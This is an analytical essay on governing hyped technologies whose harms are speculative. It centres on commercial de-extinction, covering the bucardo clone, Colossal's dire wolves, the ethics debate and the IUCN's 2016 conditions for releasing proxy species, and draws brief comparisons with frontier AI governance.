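# Governing hyped technologies with speculative harms: commercial de-extinction and frontier AI

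## What de-extinction is and why it can be compared with frontier AI

De-extinction is the attempt to use selective breeding, cloning or genome editing to make a living organism that resembles an extinct species. Breeders have tried since the 1920s to recover the aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle. A European team cloned an extinct mountain goat in 2003. Colossal Biosciences, a private company in Dallas, has led the field since 2021, with projects for the woolly mammoth, the dodo and several other animals.

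Ethicists, conservation bodies and regulators have spent more than a decade asking under what conditions such animals may be released, how to handle irreversible effects, and how far to trust claims made in publicity. The same questions apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models. No long comparison of the two fields appears to have been published, so the parallels that follow are original analysis. They are limited because the ecological harms of de-extinction remain almost wholly hypothetical, while most AI capabilities and some AI harms are documented.

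### Three routes to a proxy

Conservation scientists tend to avoid the word "de-extinction" because it suggests that the old species comes back. The Species Survival Commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN SSC) prefers the term "proxy" in its *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016). A proxy is a substitute for the extinct species in some respect, such as its looks, behaviour or ecological role. There are three ways to make one.

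Back-breeding starts from a living descendant or close relative. Over many generations, breeders choose mates that show ancestral traits until those traits collect in one animal. The German zoo directors Lutz and Heinz Heck used this method to produce Heck cattle, a breed that still exists. In *Pathways to de-extinction*, the evolutionary biologist Beth Shapiro (2016) notes that Heck cattle are aggressive and look primitive but lack some of the distinctive features of the aurochs. Shapiro later became Colossal's chief science officer. Breeders select for visible traits, but two animals can share a trait for different genetic reasons. Back-breeding also cannot recover a trait that has vanished from every living relative.

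Cloning starts with a preserved cell. A laboratory replaces the nucleus of an egg from a related species with the nucleus of that cell, then implants the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. This method produces the closest genetic match to the extinct animal, but it needs intact cells, and DNA begins to break down at death. When Shapiro wrote, the oldest frozen bodies to have yielded healthy clones were mice kept in a freezer for 16 years, a far shorter time than mammoths have been dead. Even a clone with identical DNA in its nucleus would differ from the original animal, because the egg supplies its own mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, and these carry separate genes. The clone also grows in the womb of another species, picks up different microbes and learns from animals that behave differently from its own kind.

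Genome editing, the method Colossal uses, can target species that died out longer ago. Scientists piece together the extinct animal's genome from fragments of ancient DNA, using the genome of a living relative as a guide. They compare the two genomes, change selected stretches of DNA in the relative's cells to the extinct version, and clone an animal from an edited cell. The clone is not a copy of the extinct animal because most of the differences between the genomes remain. Shapiro puts the fixed differences between mammoths and Asian elephants at around 1.4 million DNA letters. In 2016, the record for simultaneous edits was 62, all of which disabled copies of the same viral sequence. Scientists therefore choose a few traits to edit. Colossal's "dire wolves" are grey wolves with 20 edits across 14 genes, according to *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups* (Lapointe, 2026).

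Birds are harder still because the early egg is so difficult to reach that nobody could clone them when Shapiro surveyed the field. The alternative is to edit the cells that become eggs and sperm, then breed from the birds that carry the edited cells. Some extinct birds also lack a close living relative. The moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand and one of Colossal's projects, split from its nearest living relative about 60 million years ago, so that relative's genome is a poor guide to the moa's.

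Shapiro does not think this defeats the purpose. If the aim is ecological, an elephant that can survive a Siberian winter might graze and spread nutrients as mammoths did, whatever its genome. That is a fair answer to the complaint that a proxy is a fake. But a proxy justified by its ecological role has to perform that role, and nobody can fully observe whether it does before release. The record of the extinct species is a limited guide to how a partly new animal will behave in a landscape that has changed since the species disappeared.

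### The bucardo

The bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, was about as good a candidate for cloning as an extinct animal could be. Biologists caught the last one, a female called Celia, in 1999, took skin samples and froze the cells. She died in January 2000. The cells were intact, close relatives could carry the embryos, and the bucardo's habitat in the Pyrenees had hardly changed.

*First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (Folch, Cocero, Chesné and colleagues, 2009) describes two experiments in which the team fused Celia's thawed cells with emptied eggs from domestic goats. In the first experiment they made 285 embryos and judged 54 fit to transfer; in the second they transferred 154 more. In all, 57 surrogates, either Spanish ibex or ibex-goat crosses, received embryos. Seven became pregnant and one carried to term. In 2003 the team delivered a female kid by caesarean section. She looked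 normal and her nuclear DNA matched Celia's, but her lungs had physical defects and she died within minutes. José Folch told Choi (2009), for *First Extinct-Animal Clone Created*, that the team was "not especially disappointed" and meant to try again.

When the trials resumed, two Spanish biologists objected in *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat* (García-González and Margalida, 2014). They pointed out that the project used substantial public money at a time of cuts to conservation research. Every cell came from one old, infertile and highly inbred female, possibly with hereditary heart disease, which is a bad foundation for a wild population. More than 100 ibex of another subspecies were also already thriving and spreading 20 kilometres from where Celia had lived. The cost argument depends on whether the money would otherwise have gone to living species. The argument from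 the neighbouring herd is stronger because, even if cloning worked perfectly, those ibex could already meet any need for a wild goat in the mountains.

Cloning has improved since. *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two of Colossal's wolves turned two in October 2026 and that the company describes them as healthy. The bucardo remains a useful case because a public research team made it, published the failure rate in a journal and faced its critics in the scientific press, whereas much of the later argument about de-extinction concerns work that a company pays for and announces itself.

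### The companies and the public bodies

Colossal is a private company founded by Ben Lamm, its chief executive, and the Harvard geneticist George Church. It has five living "dire wolves" and has announced plans for five more species. The IUCN brings together governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, and its guidance, including its conditions for releasing a proxy, is not law. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting and using living nature. A supplementary agreement to the treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, requires that a country receive enough information to make a decision before it accepts imports of living modified organisms, which could include cloned and edited proxies. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects 1,662 domestic and 638 foreign species, according to Phelan's *US Government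 Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (2026).

The drafters of all these laws had existing species in mind. The IUCN's experts found "a policy vacuum" on proxies in 2016 and thought that authorities would have to classify them case by case. Their example was a cloned banteng, a wild ox from South-East Asia. The US Fish and Wildlife Service treated it as a hybrid that did not belong to the banteng population, but the American zoo association entered it in its breeding records as a banteng.

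Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model can write text and code, interpret images and carry out tasks with other software. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, such as DeepSeek in China, release open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall them once they are published.

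Frontier AI systems already write usable software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Their use has also caused harm. Fraudsters have cloned the voices of their victims' relatives, people have made fake sexual images of classmates, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases a chatbot invented. The gravest outcome researchers warn of is a lasting loss of human control over AI. This has not happened, and the case for expecting it rests on experiments and on arguments about how it could happen. The comparison with de-extinction is closest for speculative harms like this one.

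### The problem they share

In both fields, private firms hold most of the relevant knowledge and much of the money. Colossal does not disclose where its wolves live, to protect the animals and their keepers, so outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to report. In *The billionaire behind the new dire wolf puppies insists Pikachu isn't next* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lamm said that the company weighs shareholder value, conservation impact and the inspiration of the next generation when it chooses a project, and never wants to satisfy only one. A project could therefore go ahead because it offers shareholder value and inspiration, even if it has little conservation benefit. Lamm also said that Colossal open-sources its technology and works with 75 conservation partners, so its secrecy is far from total.

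Some of those partners are bodies that might otherwise act as a check on the company. In June 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service signed an agreement with Colossal to store and study the tissue and genes of threatened species, which the Department of the Interior announced in *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species* (2026). In September the IUCN's species commission entered a $4 million partnership with the company's nonprofit arm, as Colossal Biosciences reported in *IUCN Species Survival Commission and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership* (2026). The stated purpose of both deals is to conserve species. They show money and expertise flowing from the company to these bodies, though neither deal proves that anyone's judgement has been biased. AI governance depends on developers in a similar way, since outside testers often need the developer's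 permission, and sometimes help from its staff, to examine a model before release.

The firms also make early public promises of benefits. On its website, Colossal describes a fight "to preserve and restore Earth's diminishing biodiversity". OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Such large promises can do damage even if the firms mean them. The IUCN's experts worried about moral hazard, which arises when one party takes more risks because another will bear the consequences. If voters come to believe that later generations can revive any lost species, support for saving living ones may fall.

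Critics mostly have to argue about harm before it happens. A released proxy might become invasive, carry disease or interbreed with a living relative. The IUCN's experts listed these dangers alongside the possible benefits, and acknowledged that many entries on both lists had "little or no published evidence or analysis". A company can show the public its animals, but its promise of restored ecosystems is as speculative as a critic's prediction of damaged ones.

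### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, which policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. People can still change the course of a young technology, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's summary, quoted by the essayist Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

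The precautionary principle is a partial answer to the first half of it. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

The Rio rule is more modest than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delay, but it does not ban anything or require developers to prove that a product is safe. For speculative harms, someone must still decide which threats are credible enough to count, and judge whether a measure is cost-effective without knowing how much damage it would prevent. Some versions are stricter, such as the IUCN guidelines on invasive species from 2000, which put the burden of proof on whoever wants to import an alien species. The Rio text deals with the environment and is addressed to states, so a government that applied it to AI models would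 be extending it by analogy.

Collingridge trusted forecasting less than choosing technologies that allow mistakes to be corrected. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) revives this neglected side of his work. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if a decision proves wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and he thought competition made matters worse when every rival tried to optimise the same path.

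By these tests the two fields look different today. All five of Colossal's wolves are male and live on a company preserve, so ending the experiment would be easy. Lamm plans to engineer fertile females and let the pack breed, and control would become much harder if its descendants ever lived in the wild. Frontier AI already has expensive data centres, specialised chips and a race between rivals. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although this would anger customers. It can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights.

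Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in its course, and even a veto. Genus and Stirling also point out that he did not explain how to identify these people beforehand or how to give them influence over far more powerful firms and governments. For a mammoth-like elephant on the tundra, one could start with the people who herd and hunt there, but a widely used AI model has no comparable local population.

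## What ethicists argued before there was a company, 2003 to 2017

Philosophers, lawyers and conservation scientists worked out most of the arguments about de-extinction before Colossal existed. The bucardo's brief return in 2003 gave them a real case. The debate grew after 2012, when Revive & Restore, a nonprofit in San Francisco, began to promote the revival of the passenger pigeon and later the heath hen and the woolly mammoth. In *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species* (2013), the philosopher Ronald Sandler examined the arguments on both sides and concluded that reviving a long-extinct species can be acceptable but that nobody has a duty to do it. He called it a luxury, which people may pursue as long as it does not interfere with more important things.

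### Whether humans owe extinct species a return

According to the argument from restorative justice, people owe redress for the wrong of driving the passenger pigeon and the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator from Tasmania, to extinction. Because biotechnology may soon allow people to bring these species back, the argument goes, they have a duty to do so. The zoologist Philip Seddon (2014) noted that some supporters saw de-extinction as a "quest for redemption", and Colossal's *If we could turn back time* contains a version of the argument.

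Sandler answered that redress needs someone to receive it. A species has no mind, is not alive and has no goals apart from those of its members, so in his view nobody can wrong it. Hunters could wrong individual thylacines, but both the hunters and those animals are dead. He also rejected the idea that humanity owes the debt to nature as a whole, on the grounds that an ecosystem has no welfare beyond that of the creatures in it. In *Restitution, Restoration, and Reviving Extinct Species*, Diehm considered restitution to individuals, species and natural systems, and thought all three versions failed.

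The death of the hunters matters less than Sandler suggests, because governments outlive the people who run them. Settlers killed thylacines partly for government bounties, so a government could still make amends. Finding a recipient is harder, since descendants can accept redress on behalf of the dead after some human injustices, but few extinct species left any descendants. Philosophers who think a species has a good of its own would reject Sandler's premise, but they would still have to explain how a proxy, made by editing a living relative, makes amends to the species that people destroyed.

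Sandler took the guilt behind the argument seriously. When victims can no longer be reached, he wrote, people make amends by acknowledging the wrong, limiting the damage it causes and reforming the practices that led to it. For extinctions, that mostly means protecting the remaining species.

A second argument is that extinction took something valuable out of the world and revival would put it back. Sandler replied that much of a species' value lies in its history and surroundings. People valued passenger pigeons as wild birds that migrated in enormous flocks, and a laboratory can recover some of their genes but not that way of life. He made an exception for recently extinct species that could return to their old habitat.

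### Science and wonder

Sandler thought the new value that de-extinction might create was a better reason to pursue it. The work would advance genetics, scientists could study living approximations of lost animals, and many people would be thrilled to see a mammoth. This argument holds even if a proxy is not the original, because an edited elephant could still be scientifically interesting and wonderful to look at.

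The appeal to wonder and knowledge doesn't support very much, though. People could get the wonder from a zoo and the knowledge from a laboratory, so neither is a reason to release the animals. Wonder doesn't create a duty, either. Governments fund Mars rovers partly because people find them exciting, but a rover cannot suffer or escape into a forest. Projects that carry those risks need a stronger justification than excitement.

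### Hubris

Some critics who accuse de-extinction of hubris mean that scientists are overconfident about how well they can predict and control organisms in complex ecosystems, and will therefore do damage they did not foresee. Sandler saw some merit in this objection, especially where a project involves releasing organisms, but he thought it counted only against careless projects.

Others object that de-extinction is a technical fix that addresses the loss of species but not its causes, such as habitat destruction. This objection is fair against anyone who offers de-extinction instead of conservation, but it does not apply to a team that wants to revive a thylacine for exhibition, because that team is not proposing a conservation strategy.

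The broadest complaint concerns the character of genetic engineers, who are said to treat living things as collections of parts and to believe they can design better ones than nature has. *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* quotes Ben Minteer, who saw a refusal to accept moral and technological limits in the field and added that "things did not end very well for Prometheus". Sandler replied that critics had no evidence that most supporters think this way. *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* adds that the argument, if sound, would count against a great many other technologies.

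Overconfidence is the most useful of these charges for a regulator, who can compare a developer's predictions with what happened but has no similar way to check a scientist's attitude to nature.

### Animal welfare and surrogate mothers

Cloning between species often fails and often harms the surrogates and offspring, and the bucardo experiments show how severe that harm can be. The welfare argument is that causing suffering requires a good reason and de-extinction meets no urgent need, so people should not do it if it causes this much suffering.

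Sandler answered that de-extinction would add very little to the number of animals already used in laboratories and on farms. Laboratories in the United States used an estimated 10 to 25 million animals a year, and farms worldwide raised some 56 billion land animals. He thought existing welfare law and research oversight could deal with the increase.

That shows the problem is small, but it doesn't justify the suffering. If a revived mammoth is a luxury, as Sandler held, it is a weaker justification for a failed pregnancy than most research, such as a medical experiment that may lead to a cure. His conclusion therefore makes the welfare objection harder to answer than he allowed, at least while failure rates stay high.

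### What the same money could save

Sandler's condition that de-extinction must not draw resources away from living species raises a practical question about cost. *Making De-Extinction Mundane?* traces this worry to before the de-extinction projects, at the turn of the century, when scientists first cloned endangered animals such as the gaur, a wild ox. Joseph Bennett (2017) quantified the trade-off in *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss*.

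Bennett, a conservation researcher at Carleton University in Canada, and his colleagues chose 16 species that died out in the last thousand years. Eleven came from New Zealand, including the laughing owl and the Waitomo frog, and five from the Australian state of New South Wales, including the Lord Howe pigeon. Because nobody knows what it costs to look after a revived species, the team matched each one with a similar living species for which a government had already estimated the cost of conservation. For example, they estimated that a new population of the extinct Chatham bellbird would cost $360,000 in its first year, based on the cost of conserving the Chatham Island warbler (Carleton University, *Dr. Bennett in the New York Times*, 2017).

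They then used a prioritisation protocol, a procedure for deciding which species to conserve on a limited budget, and counted how many living species would lose their place if revived ones joined the list. They made two assumptions that favoured de-extinction. They left out the cost of creating the animals, which might reach tens of millions of dollars, and they let revived species share costs with similar living ones, as when one predator control programme protects several birds.

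The University of Queensland's *Resurrecting extinct species might come at terrible cost* (2017) reported that if the New Zealand government paid to look after its 11 revived species, it would give up the conservation of 31 living ones. Live Science's *Reviving Extinct Species* reported one exception to this loss of living species. Conserving *Coenocorypha chathamica*, an extinct snipe, would probably protect habitat for 39 living species, though the calculation excluded the cost of reviving the bird.

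If private sponsors pay for everything, however, living species lose nothing and may benefit from some of the work done for the revived ones. But the sponsors could have spent the money on living species directly, and Bennett described funding de-extinction instead as "one step forward, and three to eight steps back". In New South Wales, the sum needed to care for five revived species could conserve 42 living ones, more than eight for each revived species.

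### Whether de-extinction money is new money

Ben Novak, the lead researcher at Revive & Restore, denied that de-extinction and conservation compete for the same money. In *De-Extinction* (2018) he called the diversion of government conservation funds "a fictional scenario". He wrote that private donors had provided all the money spent explicitly on de-extinction, and that most donors to Revive & Restore's projects were technology investors who brought new money to conservation.

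This is a good reply about the cost of making the animals. Bennett's figure for New South Wales assumes that a sponsor could fund living species instead, but an investor excited by mammoths may have no interest in paying to protect frogs. The reply is stronger for venture capital, since investors expect a return that a nature reserve will not give them. It does not cover projects that spent public money, such as the bucardo team's.

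Novak wrote that conservation gained in the simulations where "some or all" of the funds came from outside, but Bennett's own summary reports a loss when outsiders pay for revival and the public pays for care, and a possible gain only when sponsors cover the care in full. Care has no end date, and a sponsor that goes bankrupt or loses interest would leave a wildlife agency to choose between paying for it and letting the animals die out again. New money at the start therefore protects the public from later costs only if the sponsor sets aside enough to cover them.

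Novak also complained that none of the 16 species would meet the published criteria for choosing candidates. Stewart Brand, the co-founder of Revive & Restore, made the same point and offered the passenger pigeon as a better test, because its flocks once helped forests regrow by breaking branches and fertilising the soil. Novak and Brand were right that results for island birds and frogs do not automatically apply to pigeons or mammoths. But Bennett chose species whose cost of care he could estimate from government plans. Nobody has such an estimate for a herd of cold-adapted elephants, and there is little reason to expect their care to cost less than a small bird's. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had doubts even about the pigeon, because the roughly 1,500 museum specimens might hold too little genetic diversity for a large breeding population and too little habitat might remain.

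Novak's point about spin-offs is harder to dismiss. Revive & Restore used 36 eggs of the greater prairie chicken, which is not endangered, to learn how to grow bird germ cells, the cells that become eggs and sperm. It obtained five cell lines. No one would risk 36 eggs of the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot with 148 birds left when Novak wrote, on an experiment that might fail. The mammoth project also drew money and attention to a herpes virus that kills young Asian elephants. Bennett's model does not count these benefits. Researchers could get many of them by developing the same methods for living species from the start, but donors might not fund that work without the promise of a mammoth.

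Bennett had no objection to people who pursue de-extinction because it is technically fascinating. He objected to those who justify it as conservation without considering what the same millions could do for living species. Sandler made a similar distinction in a commentary on the study, quoted in Popular Science's *Resurrecting extinct animals might do more harm than good* (2017). He wrote that the best-known arguments for de-extinction rest on justice and lost value, not cost-effectiveness. Poor cost-effectiveness therefore cannot refute those arguments, but it does count heavily against a company that promises to protect biodiversity.

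By then many writers agreed that de-extinction had little practical use, even when they disagreed about almost everything else. Gregory Kaebnick saw this agreement among the contributors to a special report he edited for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. In Stanford Law School's *Digging Deep Into De-Extinction*, he recalled that Seddon had defended technological intervention in conservation, while Claudio Campagna of the Wildlife Conservation Society and his co-authors had found the idea of de-extinction horrible.

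### Whether to discuss harms that have not happened

Nearly all of this debate concerned animals that nobody had made. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, had already objected to ethics of that kind in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but his objection applies to any technology that exists mainly as a promise.

He described a pattern of reasoning that he called "if and then", in which a writer begins with something that might become possible, then drops the "if" and presents a consequence that demands attention now. His clearest example was immortality. One can reasonably say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts today's research into ageing is complicit in murder.

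Nordmann thought this was harmful because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to implausible futures neglect what is already happening. He argued that both opponents and enthusiasts also make the promises more believable by treating them as settled enough to debate. He contrasted such debates with the one over global warming, in which the public asked whether the trend was real before asking what to do about it. He thought ethicists should ask how credible a promise is and whether it solves a problem that people acknowledge.

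In a book on nanoethics, the editors argued that some remote possibilities are disruptive enough to deserve thought, and that it is better to worry needlessly than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, replied that this ignores opportunity costs. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, few of them paid attention to deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter mood and personality. This is Bennett's argument applied to attention instead of money.

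A better reply is that a small chance of a very severe harm can deserve more preparation than a likely but minor one. People also have to decide which research to fund before they have its results. If ethicists wait for finished products, they will arrive at the stage Collingridge warned about, when a technology has become hard to change. The weakness of this reply is that it needs at least a rough estimate of probability. Without one, it would justify attention to any catastrophe someone can imagine.

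Two of Nordmann's examples show how hard such estimates are. According to the minutes of one workshop, brain-computer devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later and might match the speed of speech by 2020, but they did not. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence made a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann called the prospect incredible. Given what AI systems can do today, Bostrom's advice looks much sounder than Nordmann's dismissal of it.

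Nordmann could answer that a good outcome does not make a bad inference sound, and that lack of proof against a possibility is not evidence for it. His test for reasonable extrapolations also handles such cases better. He suggested that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underpins research someone is already funding. Frontier AI and de-extinction both pass that test today.

Others looked for a middle position. Armin Grunwald accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, but classed it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. An essay published by the Oxford Martin School argued that the more a writer has to guess about a technology, the more the conclusions should stay theoretical.

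By that standard the early work on de-extinction is uneven. The welfare argument drew on actual cloning results, and Bennett used actual conservation budgets, but predictions about released animals had much less evidence behind them. Sandler expected most candidates to pose little ecological danger because they would have low genetic diversity and many would breed slowly. That is a sensible guess from general biology, but nobody could test it because the animals did not exist yet.

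### Answers since the dire wolves

The birth of Colossal's wolves made some of these questions concrete, and two responses from 2026 take the old arguments in different directions. In *What Is 'De-Extinction' Really For?*, the social scientist Taylor Dotson calls the claim that de-extinction diverts resources "overly simplistic". He argues that Colossal and Revive & Restore raise money from technology investors and do not clearly take it from existing conservation work. He also says they reach people who are unmoved by calls for limits and protected areas. If viable thylacines or mammoths ever exist, their admirers will want places for them to live, which could create new support for protecting land.

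Dotson's point about money is consistent with the evidence on who has paid so far. He offers no data for his prediction about public support. Revived animals might win support for protecting habitat, or create the moral hazard that the IUCN's experts feared.

He is more persuasive on how to proceed. Precaution can also do harm, since a species can disappear while scientists wait for certainty. He recommends starting small, monitoring carefully and guarding against conflicts of interest. He also proposes a standing body of experts, tribes, community organisers and ordinary citizens to debate such experiments and turn their disagreements into safeguards. Because this body could not prohibit a project, it would find it easier to improve a developer's plans than to stop a bad project.

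*In Dire Straits* (Hoffman, Cortez and colleagues, 2026), written from the perspectives of Indigenous science and animal studies, objects that the argument over whether the wolves are "really" dire wolves has stayed almost entirely within Western science. It argues that an animal's relations with its kin, its land and other species are part of what it is, and that Colossal made its wolves without most of those relations. The company's website calls the surrogate mother only "domestic dog" and the grey wolves that supplied the cells "donors", a word that implies consent they could not give. A fourth pup died after ten days, largely unnoticed in the publicity.

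Hoffman and colleagues add to the welfare argument by asking what people owe to these particular animals now that they exist, a question that involves no speculation. Sandler's argument left this out, since it dealt with how much suffering de-extinction adds to the world's total.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They find echoes of fascism and eugenics in the company's imagery, including the names Romulus and Remus, but names and marketing are weak evidence of what a laboratory's scientists value. They also predict that revived animals will die out again if released into ecosystems without their former prey. That may be true of real dire wolves, which depended on large prey that are now extinct. But Colossal's animals are edited grey wolves, and grey wolves survived the extinctions that wiped out the dire wolf.

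Hoffman and colleagues do not reject the technology, but they want scientists to consider whole ecosystems, use the tools first on threatened species, and consult Indigenous nations as nations instead of relying on selected individuals. All the members of Colossal's Indigenous Council are Native American, although the company also plans to revive animals from Australia and New Zealand. Hoffman and colleagues say it is unclear how much the council influences decisions. Their model is the Klamath River in Oregon and California, where tribes and other local people worked together for more than two decades to bring back salmon.

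## The IUCN's 2016 conditions for releasing a proxy species

In April 2014, the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, a network of thousands of volunteer experts on wild species, formed a De-extinction Task Force to work out what a responsible attempt to revive a species would involve. Ethicists were still debating at the time whether anyone should make such an attempt. The task force finished its 38 guiding principles in May 2016, and both Colossal and its critics still cite them.

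### Who wrote the principles

Philip Seddon of the University of Otago in New Zealand chaired the group, with Axel Moehrenschlager of the Calgary Zoo as co-chair. The other nine members included Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, Claire Marris, a social scientist at King's College London, and Piero Genovesi, who chaired the IUCN's specialist group on invasive species. The IUCN SSC wanted members with a range of expertise, mostly in conservation, and no prior position for or against de-extinction.

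Seddon, who specialises in returning animals to the wild, told Hurley in *Zoologist Phil Seddon on the place of de-extinction* that he became involved when supporters began to say they wanted revived species in the wild and not just in zoos. The IUCN already had guidelines from 2013 on conservation translocation, which means moving and releasing organisms to benefit a population, species or ecosystem. In *Reintroducing resurrected species* (2014), Seddon and his colleagues turned these guidelines into ten yes-or-no questions and tried the questions on the thylacine, the Yangtze river dolphin and the Xerces blue butterfly. A "no" to any question could rule a species out, and a "don't know" meant more research was needed before anyone spent money on it. The task force kept this approach and treated the release of a proxy as a conservation translocation.

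The task force sent a first draft to the commission's steering committee and all its specialist groups, which commented between May and September 2015. It then consulted the commission's leaders at a meeting in Abu Dhabi. Seddon told Hurley that he had brought environmental philosophers into the task force. The published list of core members includes none, but Ronald Sandler, an environmental philosopher, commented on the drafts. Claudio Campagna, who had found the idea horrible, also commented, as did Stewart Brand and Ben Novak of Revive & Restore.

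Novak, one of the commenters, accused the task force in *De-Extinction* of contradicting itself, because it defined a proxy as something other than a faithful replica and then counted cloning among the ways to make a proxy. He considered a cloned bucardo to be a bucardo. If small differences in how its genes switch on and off made it something else, he argued, then California condors bred in captivity would be proxies too. *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (Davinack and Daniels, 2026) also distinguishes clones from edited animals, since a clone from a preserved cell has a direct biological link to the lost population, whereas an edited animal descends from a living species.

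Novak has a point about the definition, but the definition makes little difference to release. A herd of cloned bucardos would raise the same questions about disease, habitat and inbreeding whatever people called it, and the 2013 guidelines would still apply.

### Choosing whether to start, and with what

Under principle 1, a developer needs a positive reason to expect a conservation benefit before work begins. The benefit can be a more stable and resilient ecosystem or fewer losses among other species. Expecting no harm is not enough, because the task force thought even an ideal release would carry some risk and cost. If the aim is to restore a lost ecological function, the justification must also be ecological.

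The developer then has to ask whether a living species could do the same job (principle 2). Conservationists already use such substitutes. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* (Turner, Keyte and colleagues, 2025) describes how giant tortoises of another species are helping to control invasive plants on Mauritius in place of the extinct local tortoise. A living substitute is usually quicker and cheaper to obtain, and biologists have more information for predicting its effects. A proxy therefore has to perform the function better than the living alternative, and with less cost and risk. Seddon suggested to Hurley that people should first ask whether the ecosystem needs the lost function at all, a question the principles leave implicit.

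If no living species will do, the developer can choose a candidate (principles 3 to 5). The task force wanted developers to consider more than technical ease, including how fast the species breeds, whether it might become invasive, how it would get on with people, and whether anyone could control its numbers or reverse the release. There must also be suitable habitat where the original causes of extinction are absent or controllable. The developer should set out the conservation goal and a full plan for the species before the programme starts.

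Reversibility matters most at this stage because it depends heavily on the kind of animal. *Reintroducing resurrected species* gives three reasons why people may fail to recapture or kill released animals: they are hard to detect, they range further than expected, or they settle in places that are hard to reach. A small, secretive, fast-breeding species is therefore a poor candidate, and careful monitoring after release can only partly compensate.

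### Consent and risk

Principle 7 requires prior informed consent from local communities in areas considered for release. The wording for Indigenous peoples is oddly weaker, requiring only "special effort" to obtain their prior approval. Read literally, the principle gives local people the veto that Collingridge wanted for those affected by a technology. But the task force did not explain who speaks for a community, how much agreement is enough, or whether people can withdraw consent after the first animals arrive. It also did not say how close to a release area a community must be to count as local, which matters for animals that range widely.

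An in-depth risk assessment must also come before any release (principle 9). It has to cover ecological damage, disease, the transfer of genes to wild relatives, harm to people and their livelihoods, and failure of the project itself (principle 11). Principle 10 lists seven factors that usually raise the risk as they increase:

- the amount of environmental change since the extinction
- the time since the original form died out
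- the genetic differences between the original and the proxy
- the likelihood of unacceptable ecological effects
- the potential for harm to human interests
- the number and importance of the proxy's expected interactions with other species
- the extent to which young animals must learn essential behaviour from experienced members of their own species

Two of the seven factors, the likelihood of ecological damage and the potential for harm to people, are parts of the risk itself, so they do little to help an assessor predict it. The other five are more useful because researchers can investigate them before anyone makes an animal. The task force did not weight the factors, so two assessors could agree about all seven and still disagree about whether the total risk was acceptable.

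In Principle 12, the task force advised assessors to treat every proxy as non-native, even inside the extinct species' old range, because the proxy may behave differently from the original and the ecosystem has changed. A mammoth proxy would therefore be treated as non-native in Siberia, even though mammoths used to live there. Many countries prohibit the release of non-native species, so a developer might need an exemption.

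### Trials, removal and the measure of success

Before a full release, the developer should run a trial with confined animals and release them in stages (principle 13). The people in charge must remain able to stop the trial if unwanted effects exceed limits they set beforehand. Setting the limits early matters because, once a herd exists, its keepers have spent years and a great deal of money on it, which gives them a strong incentive to decide that the damage is tolerable.

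Every release also needs an exit strategy for removing all the animals from the release area if the effects become unacceptable (principle 17). This is the strictest condition and the most likely to fail in practice. According to *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, controlling feral mustangs in North America and dromedaries in Australia can pose major problems, and those are large animals that people know well. Principle 17 also covers only the release area, whereas the 2014 questions included offspring and "any wider area" the animals might reach.

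Removing every released animal might not undo the harm, because a parasite or gene could already have passed into another population. The task force warned that some bad effects might appear only long after release. An exit strategy is therefore most useful against harms that stop when the animals are removed, such as overgrazing or attacks on livestock. Similarly, AI developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

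The developer also has to define success in advance, with clear goals and concrete objectives for each (principles 22 to 25). The task force accepted that one could call a live birth "de-extinction", but it judged conservation success by how the animals perform in the wild, whether their population lasts and how they affect the ecosystem. Davinack and Daniels distinguish five things a project might restore: an evolutionary lineage, its genetic diversity, its physical traits, its ecological function, and the whole community it lived in. Each needs different evidence, and success with one does not imply success with another. For example, producing an elephant with thick fur would meet a goal about physical traits but would not show that the animal can protect permafrost. If a company did not set its goal beforehand, it could claim success based on whichever of the five it had achieved.

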